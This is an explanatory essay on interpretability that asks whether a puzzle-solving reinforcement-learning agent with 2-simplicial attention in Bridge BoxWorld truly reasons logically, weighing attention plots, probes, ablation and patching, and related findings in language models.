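# How to tell whether a neural agent that solves puzzles has learned logical reasoning

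## The puzzle, the agent and the question

In reinforcement learning, a neural network, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. It picks moves, some of which earn a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make the moves that led to reward more likely. Agents can become very good at puzzles that people solve by deduction, but they may not be deducing anything. Training rewards only winning, so an agent can learn a shortcut, a rule that wins on the training puzzles but fails on other puzzles that obey the same laws. An agent with a shortcut can have the same win rate as one that works out the right moves, so the win rate alone doesn't show which one training produced.

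This problem applies to neural networks in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying their internals, points out that two networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs may compute them in radically different ways, one relying on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts.

In *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019) studied this question in one small agent. They trained it on a key-and-lock puzzle with a clear logical structure, then looked inside it for a logically correct way of playing. They could not identify one, and they left open whether the agent reasons. A revised version appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Clift, Doryn and colleagues, 2020).

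### BoxWorld and bridge BoxWorld

The puzzle is based on BoxWorld, which Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind designed to require planning and reasoning about relations between objects (*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The board is a small grid of pixels. A key is a single coloured pixel. A locked box is two coloured pixels side by side, with the lock on the right and the content, usually another key, on the left. The player, a dark grey pixel, moves up, down, left or right. It picks up a loose key by walking over it, and opens a box by stepping on the lock while holding a key of the same colour. One box contains the Gem, a white pixel, and getting it wins the level.

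The puzzle is difficult because each key works only once. A pink key may fit two boxes with pink locks, only one of which is on the way to the Gem. The other is a distractor, and a player who opens it has used up the key and can no longer win. Reaching the Gem earns +10, opening a box on the correct path earns +1, and opening a distractor earns -1 and ends the level. In the version that Clift and colleagues programmed, picking up a loose key also earns +1. An agent that moves at random solves 2.3% of levels with one box to open and 0.0% of levels with four.

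Zambaldi and colleagues also tried an easier variant in which any given key fits only one box. Suppose one player traces the chain of boxes back from the Gem and opens only what the chain requires, while another opens whatever lock matches the colour of the key it holds. Both win in the easier variant, so someone who watched only those levels could not tell them apart. In ordinary BoxWorld, the second player sometimes finds two locks that match its key and has to guess.

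In Bridge BoxWorld, the variant that Clift and colleagues built, the Gem has two locks of different colours, and the player must hold both keys at once. The board has two loose keys, and each starts a solution path that leads to one of the Gem's keys. The two paths have the same length and share no colours. Instead of the old distractors, a board may contain a single trap called the bridge, a box whose lock colour belongs to one path and whose key belongs to the other. Opening the bridge gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The other rewards are unchanged.

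One of their sample boards shows why opening the bridge makes the puzzle unsolvable. The upper path runs from a loose green key to an orange key to a dark green key, and the lower path runs from a loose magenta key to a purple key to a blue key. The Gem requires the dark green and blue keys. The bridge has an orange lock and contains a purple key. A player who opens it uses up the only orange key to get a purple key, which the lower path supplies anyway, and can no longer get the dark green key.

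Clift and colleagues label such boards by puzzle type, a triple $(a, b, c)$. The solution length, $a$, is the number of locked boxes on one path, including the Gem's. They number the key colours on the upper path from 1 to $a$, moving away from the Gem, and those on the lower path from $a+1$ to $2a$ in the same way. The bridge source, $b$, is the number of the colour that opens the bridge, and the bridge target, $c$, is the number of the colour inside it. On the sample board orange is 2 and purple is 5, so the type is (3, 2, 5).

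In training, the solution length was equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the bridge could start and end anywhere on its two paths, and half of the boards had no bridge. A player cannot fail a board without a bridge, so an agent that has learned to open boxes but has learned nothing about bridges still wins at least half the time. There are fourteen puzzle types (one of length 1, four of length 2, nine of length 3), and they are far from equally common. If the draws are independent, type (1, 1, 2) accounts for a third of all boards with a bridge, while each type of length 3 accounts for one in 27.

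Clift and colleagues interpret the puzzle as logic by reading each colour as the proposition "a key of this colour is obtainable". A loose key is then an axiom, and a locked box is an implication from the colour of its lock to the colour of the key inside. Opening the box consumes the key that fits the lock, so the implication belongs to linear logic, in which using a premise uses it up. A way of reaching the Gem corresponds to a proof that the Gem is obtainable.

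The bridge also changes what a player has to notice. In ordinary BoxWorld, as the published version explains, a player can recognise a dead end because the key at the end of it has a colour that appears nowhere else on the board. The player can then work backwards from there, one key-lock pair at a time. In bridge BoxWorld every path eventually reaches the Gem, so there is no dead end to work backwards from. Clift and colleagues give a correct rule for locating the bridge, using pairs of boxes that share a lock colour or a key colour, but each such pair involves three colours at once. They say only that it is "less clear" how step-by-step pairwise reasoning would find the bridge, which leaves open the possibility that it could.

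### From pixels to a move

Clift and colleagues compared two agents. The relational agent closely follows the design of Zambaldi and colleagues, and the simplicial agent adds one more kind of attention to the same network.

Both receive the board as an image. The boards have 7 rows and 9 columns, and a tenth column shows the inventory, the keys that the player holds. Two convolutional layers process the image first. Each slides a window of 2 by 2 pixels across the image and applies the same learned function at every position. The first layer produces 12 numbers per position, and the second produces 24. Because the windows never extend past the edge, the grid shrinks from 7 by 10 to 5 by 8. A learned matrix then expands the 24 numbers at each position to 62, and the network appends two coordinates that record the position. The resulting 40 vectors of 64 numbers each are the entities.

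Each entity mixes information from up to nine tiles, because two 2-by-2 windows applied one after the other cover a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. Clift and colleagues still found in the trained agents a strong relation between each tile and one particular entity. They assume this relation whenever they refer to, for example, the entity for the top lock on the Gem.

The 40 entities then pass twice through an attention block, which uses the same weights both times. In each pass, every entity takes in information from other entities, two dense layers (layers in which every input feeds every output) transform that information, and the network adds the result to the old entity and rescales the sum. After the second pass, the network applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each of the 64 coordinates across the 40 entities. Four more dense layers, each 256 units wide, process those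 64 numbers. The network then outputs four scores, which set the probabilities of moving in each of the four directions, and an estimate of future reward, which is used in training.

The agent has no memory of earlier moves and sees only the current image. So if it does work out where the bridge is, it must do so from scratch at every step, using only two rounds of attention and a few dense layers. That leaves little room for a long deduction, although the puzzles are short too. Clift and colleagues trained four copies of each agent for up to 5.5 billion steps.

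### Ordinary attention

Attention is the one part of the network where distant tiles can influence each other before the pooling, which makes it the obvious place to look for any reasoning about which key fits which lock. From each entity $e_i$ the network computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i = W^Q e_i$, a key $k_i = W^K e_i$ and a value $v_i = W^V e_i$. (This sort of key has nothing to do with the keys on the board.) The value is the information that an entity can pass on. The query of the receiving entity and the key of the sending entity determine how much of it gets through:

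$$v_i' = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{s=1}^{N} \exp(q_i \cdot k_s)}\; v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns a list of these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called the attention weights. If there were only three entities, and one query had scores of 2, 0 and 0 with their keys, the weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the updated vector would consist mostly of the first entity's value. Zambaldi and colleagues divide each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Clift and colleagues leave out that division, but the idea is the same.

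Before training, queries and keys are random, and random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to one another. All the scores are therefore close to zero, every weight is close to 1/40, and each entity receives a nearly uniform average of the whole board. According to Clift and colleagues, if another entity regularly holds information that helps to earn reward, training can turn the query towards that entity's key until its weight dominates the sum.

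Both agents run two such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Each head can learn to track a different relation, and in both agents one head learned to link tiles that belong together by colour.

### Attention to pairs

An ordinary attention weight relates two entities, but some facts involve three. Clift and colleagues give the example of a block that rests on two others and falls if either is removed. This is awkward to express as a list of facts about pairs of blocks. The Gem in bridge BoxWorld is similar because it requires two keys together.

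They therefore added a kind of attention in which an entity takes in information from pairs of entities. Geometers call an edge between two points a 1-simplex and a triangle on three points a 2-simplex, hence the name 2-simplicial attention. Each entity now gets four further vectors: a query $p_i$, two keys $l_i^1$ and $l_i^2$, and a value $u_i$. In place of the dot product stands the unsigned scalar triple product, which assigns one number to three vectors:

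$$\langle a, b, c \rangle = \lVert (a \cdot b)\,c - (a \cdot c)\,b + (b \cdot c)\,a \rVert$$

The score is zero when the three vectors are at right angles to one another. It reaches its maximum, the product of the three lengths, exactly when the vectors are linearly dependent, meaning they lie in a common plane. Two vectors that point the same way always lie in a plane with any third, so the score can reach its maximum when only two of the three match. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a real three-way relation than the triangle picture suggests.

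Let $z_{jk} = \langle p_i, l_j^1, l_k^2 \rangle$ be the score that entity $i$ gives to the pair $(j, k)$. The update then copies the form of ordinary attention, with pairs in place of single entities:

$$v_i' = \sum_{j,k} \frac{\exp(z_{jk})}{\sum_{s,t} \exp(z_{st})}\; B(u_j \otimes u_k)$$

The symbol $u_j \otimes u_k$ denotes the table of all products of one coordinate of $u_j$ with one coordinate of $u_k$. Each vector has 48 coordinates, so the table has 2,304 entries, and $B$ is a learned linear map that reduces it to 48 numbers. George Boole modelled "and" as a product in the nineteenth century, and Clift and colleagues used multiplication because they wanted a network that could combine two pieces of information in a similar way.

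Attending to pairs of entities takes much more computation than attending to single ones. With 40 entities, ordinary attention needs 1,600 scores per head, while unrestricted 2-simplicial attention would need 64,000, because the number of scores grows with the cube of the number of entities. To reduce this number, Clift and colleagues added two virtual entities, extra vectors that correspond to no place on the board, and allowed only these to serve as the pair $(j, k)$. That leaves four possible pairs for each of the 40 standard entities, or 160 scores.

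The virtual entities start as fixed learned vectors that contain nothing about the current board. During the first pass, they collect information from the board through ordinary attention. In the second pass, 2-simplicial attention can combine this information for the first time and send it to the standard entities, where the network joins it to the output of the ordinary heads. The network then discards the virtual entities. So on any particular puzzle, the only substantial difference between the simplicial agent and the relational agent is what the 2-simplicial head contributes in the second pass. The simplicial agent won more often, and Clift and colleagues take this to suggest that the head's contribution contains information about avoiding bridges. That seems right, but the information could come from either a deduction or a shortcut.

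Later work on 2-simplicial attention also has to deal with its cubic complexity. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, revived the method for language models with a simpler score, the sum over coordinates of the product of all three vectors. Instead of using virtual entities, they restrict each position to pairs from a window of 512 positions for one key and 32 for the other. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) starts from nearly the same score and the same cubic complexity.

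### Probes, ablation and patching

We can study a network like this by plotting its attention weights. Three other techniques will be just as important, and a restaurant kitchen is a reasonable analogy for all of them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a particular fact, such as whether the board contains a bridge, from a network's internal activity. If the probe is nearly always right, the information is present in that activity, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions that the network may not use it.

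Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with an average, to see what changes. For example, if a restaurant sends its grill cook home and the steaks stop but the salads keep coming, the steaks depended on the grill cook. The 2-simplicial head is a natural candidate for ablation in the simplicial agent.

Patching replaces part of the network's activity during one run with values from another run. In the kitchen, somebody would swap table four's slip at the grill for table nine's, change nothing else, and watch whether table four gets table nine's steak. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes a common use of patching, in which researchers copy activity from a run that gave the correct answer into a run on slightly altered input that gave a wrong answer, then check whether the correct answer returns.

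Barez and colleagues sort these methods by the claims they can support. A probe alone shows only a correlation. Ablation and patching are interventions, so they can show that a component helps cause the behaviour. But a successful patch is evidence of a causal contribution only in the set-up tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda, two specialists in patching, not to treat a successful patch as a complete explanation of the algorithm.

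### Three kinds of evidence

Arguments that BoxWorld agents reason have relied on their attention patterns, their behaviour in altered puzzles, and a comparison with a written-down strategy. Zambaldi and colleagues used the first two. They drew the attention weights as arrows on the board and argued that the arrows fit what a computation about keys and locks should look like. They also tested the trained agent, without further training, on kinds of levels withheld from its training, such as levels with longer chains of boxes.

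Clift and colleagues proposed a stricter test. In their view, anyone who wants to credit the agent with logical reasoning should first have an explicit strategy, a rule for play that can be written down and checked for correctness. The procedure that a trained agent's weights carry out is an implicit strategy. The next step is to find in the network a homomorphic image of the explicit strategy, meaning a structure whose parts and steps correspond to those of the strategy, possibly with some detail lost. They looked for one in the attention of their best simplicial agent.

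## What attention patterns show about an agent's reasoning

### Keys and the locks they open

The original BoxWorld agent offers the best case for reading an agent's reasoning from its attention. Zambaldi and colleagues took an example level and drew arrows from each object on the solution path to the objects it attended to, with fainter arrows for smaller weights. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, and matching keys to locks is the basic rule of the puzzle. In another, each key attended mostly to the player, which might help the network compute distances. Nobody had built either relation into the network.

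An attention head that links a key to its lock may only have learned to match colours, since the two have the same colour. A head scores two entities by comparing a query vector $W^Q e_i$ with a key vector $W^K e_j$. If training makes the matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ similar, entities that look alike will tend to get high scores, and a pink key will attend to a pink lock simply because both are pink. Such a head would link two pink locks just as readily, although neither can open the other.

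Zambaldi and colleagues noticed this and repeated the analysis with one-hot inputs, which replace the colour with a list of zeros containing a single 1, whose position identifies the kind of object. The pairing of keys with locks was now arbitrary, so (to make up an example) symbol 3 might open symbol 11. Two different one-hot lists always have a dot product of zero, so symbol 3 resembles symbol 11 no more than it resembles any other symbol. To link the two, the network has to learn the pairing from play and store it in its weights. With these inputs, they still found evidence that keys and the locks they open attend to each other. All the objects attended to the player's location, and the player and the Gem attended to each other and to themselves. They report these findings without numbers.

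The network with one-hot inputs is a good control because it shows that key-lock attention can arise in this architecture when resemblance can't help. But its weights differ from those of the agent that plays from coloured pixels, so that agent may still be matching colours.

Even in the one-hot network, a head that links keys to locks may contain only a lookup table of which key opens which lock. Any competent player needs such a table, including one who never thinks ahead. Zambaldi and colleagues describe these weights as reflecting the options open to the agent once it has a key. A player who traces the chain of boxes back from the Gem and a player who opens the first lock that fits both need to know those options, so their arrows would look the same.

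A different result from the same experiments is better evidence of reasoning in several steps. When the wrong branches were one box long, an agent with a single attention block reached top performance. When they were three boxes long, the agent needed more blocks. That is what we'd expect if each block lets the agent follow a chain of boxes a little further, which is how Zambaldi and colleagues interpret it. More blocks also mean more computation of every kind, so the result doesn't establish that the agent follows chains, but at least it connects the attention to how well the agent plays. (Their tests on longer chains and unfamiliar key-lock pairs make the same connection.)

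### What the simplicial agent attends to

Clift and colleagues examined attention both to look for logical reasoning and to check that their agent had learned to use the 2-simplicial head. They concluded that it had learned to use the head. They call their answers to these questions "anecdotal" because they got them by looking at visualisations of play. Most of the details concern the best of their four simplicial agents. They saw similar patterns in all four, but the roles of the heads and virtual entities varied between agents.

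In the first pass, one of the two ordinary heads seems to track the inventory. At the start of an episode, every standard entity spreads its attention over entities 7, 15, 23 and 31, which lie on the right edge of the 5-by-8 grid. When the player picks up the first loose key, the attention concentrates on entity 7, and after the second key, on entities 7 and 15.

The positions of the patches support this reading. The inventory fills from the top, and only entities on the right-hand edge have patches that include any of it. Only entity 7's 3-by-3 patch contains the top slot, and only the patches of entities 7 and 15 contain the second. So the attention shifts to exactly the entities whose patches contain a key the player holds.

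The other ordinary head links tiles of the same colour. Clift and colleagues identify it with the key-lock head that Zambaldi and colleagues described, but their agent plays from coloured pixels and they report no one-hot version, so colour matching remains the simplest explanation. Colour matching is useful in bridge BoxWorld because the bridge shares its colours with other boxes, so any method of locating it has to compare colours across the board. But it is just as useful for finding a lock that fits the key in hand, which requires no reasoning about bridges.

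The 2-simplicial head matters only in the second pass. In a typical step, most entities attend strongly to the same pair of virtual entities, a pattern Clift and colleagues call generic attention. The exceptions are often the two locks on the Gem, the player, and entities 7 and 15, which are associated with the inventory. These are plausible places to find interesting attention, since winning requires two keys in the inventory and a player at the Gem's locks. Clift and colleagues illustrate this with three moments of play, one from a puzzle of type (3, 2, 5) and two from puzzles of type (3, 3, 5).

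### An "and" at step 18

Clift and colleagues work through one of these moments, step 18 of the (3, 2, 5) episode, in detail. The entity being updated is number 25, the bottom lock on the Gem.

In the first pass, the first virtual entity attends to entity 1 in the first head, and the second attends to entity 0 in the second head. Clift and colleagues approximate the results as $v_1 \oplus 0$ and $0 \oplus v_0$, where $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the values of entities 1 and 0, and the symbol $\oplus$ places the outputs of the two heads side by side. In the second pass, entity 25 gives a weight of nearly 1 to the pair made up of the first and second virtual entities. The 2-simplicial head therefore sends it approximately

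$$\tilde{B}\big((v_1 \oplus 0) \otimes (0 \oplus v_0)\big)$$

where $\tilde{B}$ combines the head's value matrix with the learned map $B$. Following Boole and the logician Jean-Yves Girard, Clift and colleagues read this product as "and": consider entity 1 and entity 0 together. They read a sum over several pairs as "or".

The product alone is not evidence that the agent has learned conjunction. Multiplication is part of the architecture, so a 2-simplicial head computes products of pairs even with random weights. Training determines which pair an entity attends to, what information the pair contains, and what later layers do with the result, so a logical interpretation has to be based on these.

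The approximation also leaves out three operations that the network applies to the virtual entities at the end of the first pass. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the whole vector, so the size of each contribution depends on all the others. The feedforward network (the block's two dense layers) can mix the outputs of the two heads, so the vector may no longer divide into a first half and a second half. The skip connection adds the virtual entity's old vector to the new information.

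The skip connection matters most for the "and". Suppose we ignore the other two operations and write the updated virtual entities as $a + c_1$ and $b + c_2$, where $a$ and $b$ came from the board, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the fixed vectors that the virtual entities started with. Their product is

$$(a + c_1) \otimes (b + c_2) = a \otimes b + a \otimes c_2 + c_1 \otimes b + c_1 \otimes c_2$$

Only the first term combines two pieces of information about the board. The second and third each carry one piece, much as ordinary attention would, and the fourth is the same on every board. If the second and third terms are large, the head may be working mostly as an ordinary head that uses more computation. Clift and colleagues don't report how large these terms are.

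Leaving out a skip connection is a large simplification in this family of networks. *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* (Dussolle and Liò, 2025) extends 2-simplicial attention to larger groups of entities and proves that, under certain assumptions, stacking such layers without skip connections makes the vectors for all the entities converge towards a single vector. The simplicial agent makes only two passes, too few for that limit to describe it, but the theorem shows how much a skip connection can affect the result.

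The zeros in the approximation are also doubtful. The attention weights in each head add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. If the first virtual entity singles out no entity in the second head, it still receives an average of all the entities' values from that head, which needn't be close to zero.

The attention in the first pass was also less concentrated than it appears in the published figures. To make the figures easier to read, Clift and colleagues doubled the virtual entities' scores before the softmax, which squares the ratio between any two weights. For example, if one of 42 entities gets five times the weight of each of the others, doubling the scores raises its weight from about 0.11 to about 0.38. In a footnote, they report the weights at step 18 without the doubling. For the first virtual entity, one entity's weight was more than one standard deviation above the mean. For the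 second, two entities' weights were, and the formula includes only one of those two entities.

It is also unclear what entities 0 and 1 represent, because entities match tiles only loosely. These two are neighbours in the top left corner, and their nine-pixel patches share six pixels. Under the rules Clift and colleagues use to lay out their boards, a box in that corner would have its key and lock on the tiles for these two entities. Both patches contain both tiles. So if a box stood there at step 18, either entity alone could have contained everything about it, and the product would have combined two overlapping views of the same box. The Gem's locks call for a very different sort of conjunction, such as "the dark green key and the blue key".

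A more direct test would compare four versions of a board, in which both supposed facts hold, only the first holds, only the second holds, or neither holds. If the head computes a conjunction that the agent uses, some effect on the bottom lock's entity and on the agent's next move should appear only when both facts hold. Three moments of play can suggest which facts to test, but they can't replace that comparison.

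### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study language were already arguing about whether attention weights explain anything. Later in the dispute, they distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. The arrows from keys to locks are clearly plausible.

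*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's output, using eight text-classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word's representation, and how much it changes when the word is deleted. Those two measures agreed well with each other, but attention did not agree very strongly with either. Next, they replaced only the attention weights in the trained models, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily and concluded that the original weights couldn't be a faithful explanation, since very different weights would have "explained" the same output.

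In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, ignoring everything earlier in the network. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always had a larger effect than removing a random item. But in the vast majority of cases, removing it didn't change the decision, even in models whose attention typically covered ten or fewer sentences. One reason may be redundancy, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

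Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of importance until the decision changed, comparing different rankings. Ranking items by gradient, meaning how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight, did better than ranking them by the weights themselves. In 10 of the 16 models that processed words in context, it found a smaller set of items that changed the decision in over half of the test cases. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and shouldn't be used to justify a decision.

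Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures but rejected their argument based on replacing attention weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, don't come from any model that training could have produced. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, and they proposed four tests of their own.

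In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights at equal values. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a dataset of news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a task of predicting diabetes from hospital records. They dropped the news datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another test, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. It hardly varied on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but on part of the diabetes data it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

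For their other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained whole models to produce unusual attention weights while making the same predictions. The alternatives they found were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then gave various sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation, to see which ones helped. On the diabetes task, the simple model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the ordinarily trained model's weights, and 0.503 with the unusual ones. The unusual weights also did badly on two other datasets, but on the anaemia task they did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). So trained attention contains information about which words matter, at least where a model needs attention, and the amount depends on the dataset.

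In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a reinforcement learning agent's output. They reviewed how researchers had used these maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They then turned explanations of Atari agents' behaviour into predictions about what would happen if part of the game changed, and tested them. They concluded that saliency maps are best used to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it. According to Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Atrey and colleagues found that researchers had verified only 7% of interpretability claims by experiment.

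Only some of these criticisms carry over to BoxWorld. The early papers in the debate mostly studied text classifiers in which each word's vector already contained information about the surrounding words before the attention layer, so different attention weights can easily give the same answer. In the BoxWorld agents, attention is the only link between distant tiles before the pooling, and Zambaldi and colleagues' control agents, which used convolutions instead of attention, did much worse. The BoxWorld agents evidently need attention, which is the minimum that Wiegreffe and Pinter ask for. The objections of Serrano and Smith and of Atrey and colleagues still apply, because they concern drawing conclusions about a particular decision from a picture of the weights.

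The dispute over attention was never settled in general. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that one later contribution found that the answer depends heavily on the task. More recent work tends to use attention as one measurement among several. Selder and colleagues, for instance, warn that looking at a few frames from a trained agent invites "post-hoc storytelling", so they average saliency over many inputs, track it through training, and pair it with tests of behaviour. In one experiment they built three versions of Pong that look the same but reward different things. They measured how much each agent relied on each of two balls, then put 20 agents through 100 trials in which an agent could interact with only one ball. They also swapped the balls' colours to check whether the agents relied on colour, a control similar in purpose to the one-hot inputs. They report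 that, across their experiments, differences in saliency corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were instructed to avoid. One hypothesis was that a model fails when it attends too much to the forbidden word and too little to "do not". In the cases where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "do not" was 0.006 both times. Since attention was practically the same whether the model failed or succeeded, these measurements don't explain the difference. The study describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, which doesn't directly indicate how the model uses the information.

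### Which entities a head reads, and what it passes on

An attention plot from BoxWorld shows the routing, or how strongly queries and keys connect two entities, but not the values, which are the information that passes between them.

How much an entity contributes depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose an entity gives a weight of 0.9 to a value vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 to a value vector of length 2. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the entity with the fainter arrow in an attention plot contributes more than twice as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a 2020 proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues to account for the size of the transformed vectors as well as the weights. Neither BoxWorld analysis does this in its attention plots.

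Even a correctly sized arrow in an attention plot doesn't show what information is passed. When a pink key attends to a pink lock, the lock's entity could pass on its position, which would help the player walk there. Its patch also covers the neighbouring tile, so it could instead pass on the colour of the key inside the box, which would help the agent work out what opening the box leads to. An agent that opens the first lock that fits needs only the position, whereas an agent that follows chains of boxes needs the colour. Both agents would produce the same attention plot, and a control that changes how keys and locks are encoded doesn't distinguish them.

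Probes and patching could distinguish them. A probe could test whether, after the first pass, the pink key's entity contains the colour of the key inside the pink box. If it does, a researcher could replace the value that the lock sends with the value from a board where the box holds a different key, and see whether the agent changes its route. Clift and colleagues report no such experiment on the simplicial agent, but they suggest that "logic probes" should eventually automate the search for a logically correct strategy.

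### Does the extra head help the agent avoid bridges?

Clift and colleagues infer from the simplicial agent's higher win rate that the 2-simplicial head's output is informative about avoiding bridges. This inference doesn't depend on interpreting individual weights.

Part of this is sound, because a higher win rate does mean that the simplicial agent avoids bridges more often. A player can't fail a board that has no bridge, and the training episodes had no time limit, so an agent that loses must have opened a bridge.

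The inference from the agent to the head is weaker. The head's output is the only nontrivial difference between the two designs, but training produced different weights throughout the two networks. The head might have made some useful feature easier to learn during training, then become unimportant once the ordinary heads and dense layers had learned to use that feature. In that case, the finished agent would avoid bridges well while getting little information about them from the 2-simplicial head.

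The head also adds a lot of capacity. The relational agent uses 12,288 weights to produce the queries, keys and values for both of its ordinary heads (a 64-by-64 matrix for each of the three). The map $B$ alone has $48 \times 48 \times 48 = 110{,}592$ weights, nine times as many. Clift and colleagues also tried a deeper relational agent, with four attention blocks instead of two, and neither of two trials exceeded a win rate of 0.85. This makes it less likely that extra rounds of ordinary attention would have been enough. But the blocks in their agents share weights, so doubling the number of blocks presumably added none. A relational agent with as many weights as the simplicial agent would be a fairer comparison.

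The relational agent also has no virtual entities, so it lacks a place to collect a summary of the whole board and send it back to every tile. In the simplicial agent, most entities attend to the same pair of virtual entities and so receive nearly the same message. This shared summary may explain the simplicial agent's advantage, with the multiplication of pairs adding little. Training an agent whose virtual entities send their information back through ordinary attention could test this.

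The most direct check is to ablate the head by replacing its output in the second pass with that output's average over many boards, without retraining, and then count how often the agent opens bridges. An average is better than zero here because the network always normalises this output and the later layers have never received zeros. (Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for a similar reason.) If the agent opened many more bridges but still collected keys and opened ordinary boxes normally, that would be strong evidence for Clift and colleagues' inference. If it played badly overall, the head would matter, but there would be no reason to link it to bridges in particular.

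Patching could also show whether the head's output encodes which box is the bridge. One would copy the head's output from one board to another that differs only in which box is the bridge. An agent that relied on the head for this information should then avoid the wrong box. Clift and colleagues report neither experiment, but they released the code and trained weights, so others could run both. Until someone does, their inference is a reasonable guess.

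### Two-simplicial attention in language models

If 2-simplicial attention helped the agent because it is especially suited to logic, we might expect it to help mainly with logical tasks elsewhere too. We can roughly check this by looking at its renewed use in language models.

Roy and colleagues trained language models of three sizes with 2-simplicial attention in every fourth layer and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, which is lower when a model gives those answers a higher probability. The table shows the change from the ordinary model, so negative numbers are improvements. Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token, or unit of text.

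| Test | 1 billion active parameters | 2 billion | 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | +0.79% | −1.51% | −2.27% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | +0.19% | −1.19% | −1.06% |
| MMLU-pro (a harder version) | −0.01% | −0.71% | −2.15% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | +0.88% | −1.00% | −0.45% |

The new attention gave no benefit in the smallest models. In the largest, mathematics scores improved most, as we would expect if the new attention were especially suited to logic. But programming scores improved least, and programming seems to require at least as much logic as a test of general knowledge. Roy and colleagues also estimate that the advantage grows with model size, with the largest change in the rate of improvement on MMLU-pro, followed by GSM8k, but they fitted each trend to only three models. All four tests require other skills besides reasoning, so none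 measures logic alone.

*Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* reports results on more ordinary text. Das, Gupta and Gupta replaced the six ordinary attention layers of a 24-layer model with an approximate form of 2-simplicial attention, kept the number of parameters nearly equal, and trained both versions on the same 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. The change lowered the loss on unseen pages from 2.35 to 2.32, and lowered perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 30 to 28.5 on Wikipedia text. These gains are small and come from one model size and one random seed. But predicting general text requires little formal deduction, so together with the weak result on programming, the gains suggest that the benefit isn't specific to logic.

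These language models use a simpler score than Clift and colleagues' agent, have no virtual entities, and multiply the two value vectors coordinate by coordinate, without a learned map like $B$. A gain in one system is therefore weak evidence about the source of the gain in the other.

Theory gives a more exact idea of where attention to pairs should help. In a problem called Match3, a network receives a list of whole numbers and must decide, for each one, whether adding two numbers from the list to it can give a multiple of a fixed number $M$. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* cites work showing that problems of this kind are hard for a single layer of ordinary attention. Roy and colleagues prove that a single head of one form of 2-simplicial attention can solve Match3. Attention to pairs suits Match3 because each answer depends on three items at once, but many problems with that feature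 don't involve logical deduction.

The proof also assumes that the head can compare every pair of items in the list. The simplicial agent's head has only four pairs to choose from, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the head can find a three-way relation on the board.

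## Logical reasoning defined as following an explicit strategy

To test a network for logical reasoning, we first need to say what it would look like there. In an appendix to the 2019 version of their paper, Clift and colleagues concede that it is "no simple matter" to define logical reasoning, or to recognise it in an animal or a trained network, and they turn to Aristotle for a working definition.

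### Argument games

Clift and colleagues read Aristotle as studying logic to win arguments. In such an argument, one player asserts and defends a proposition, and the other tries to refute it. An observer watches many of these games and tries to learn general patterns that predict the winner from a position partway through a game.

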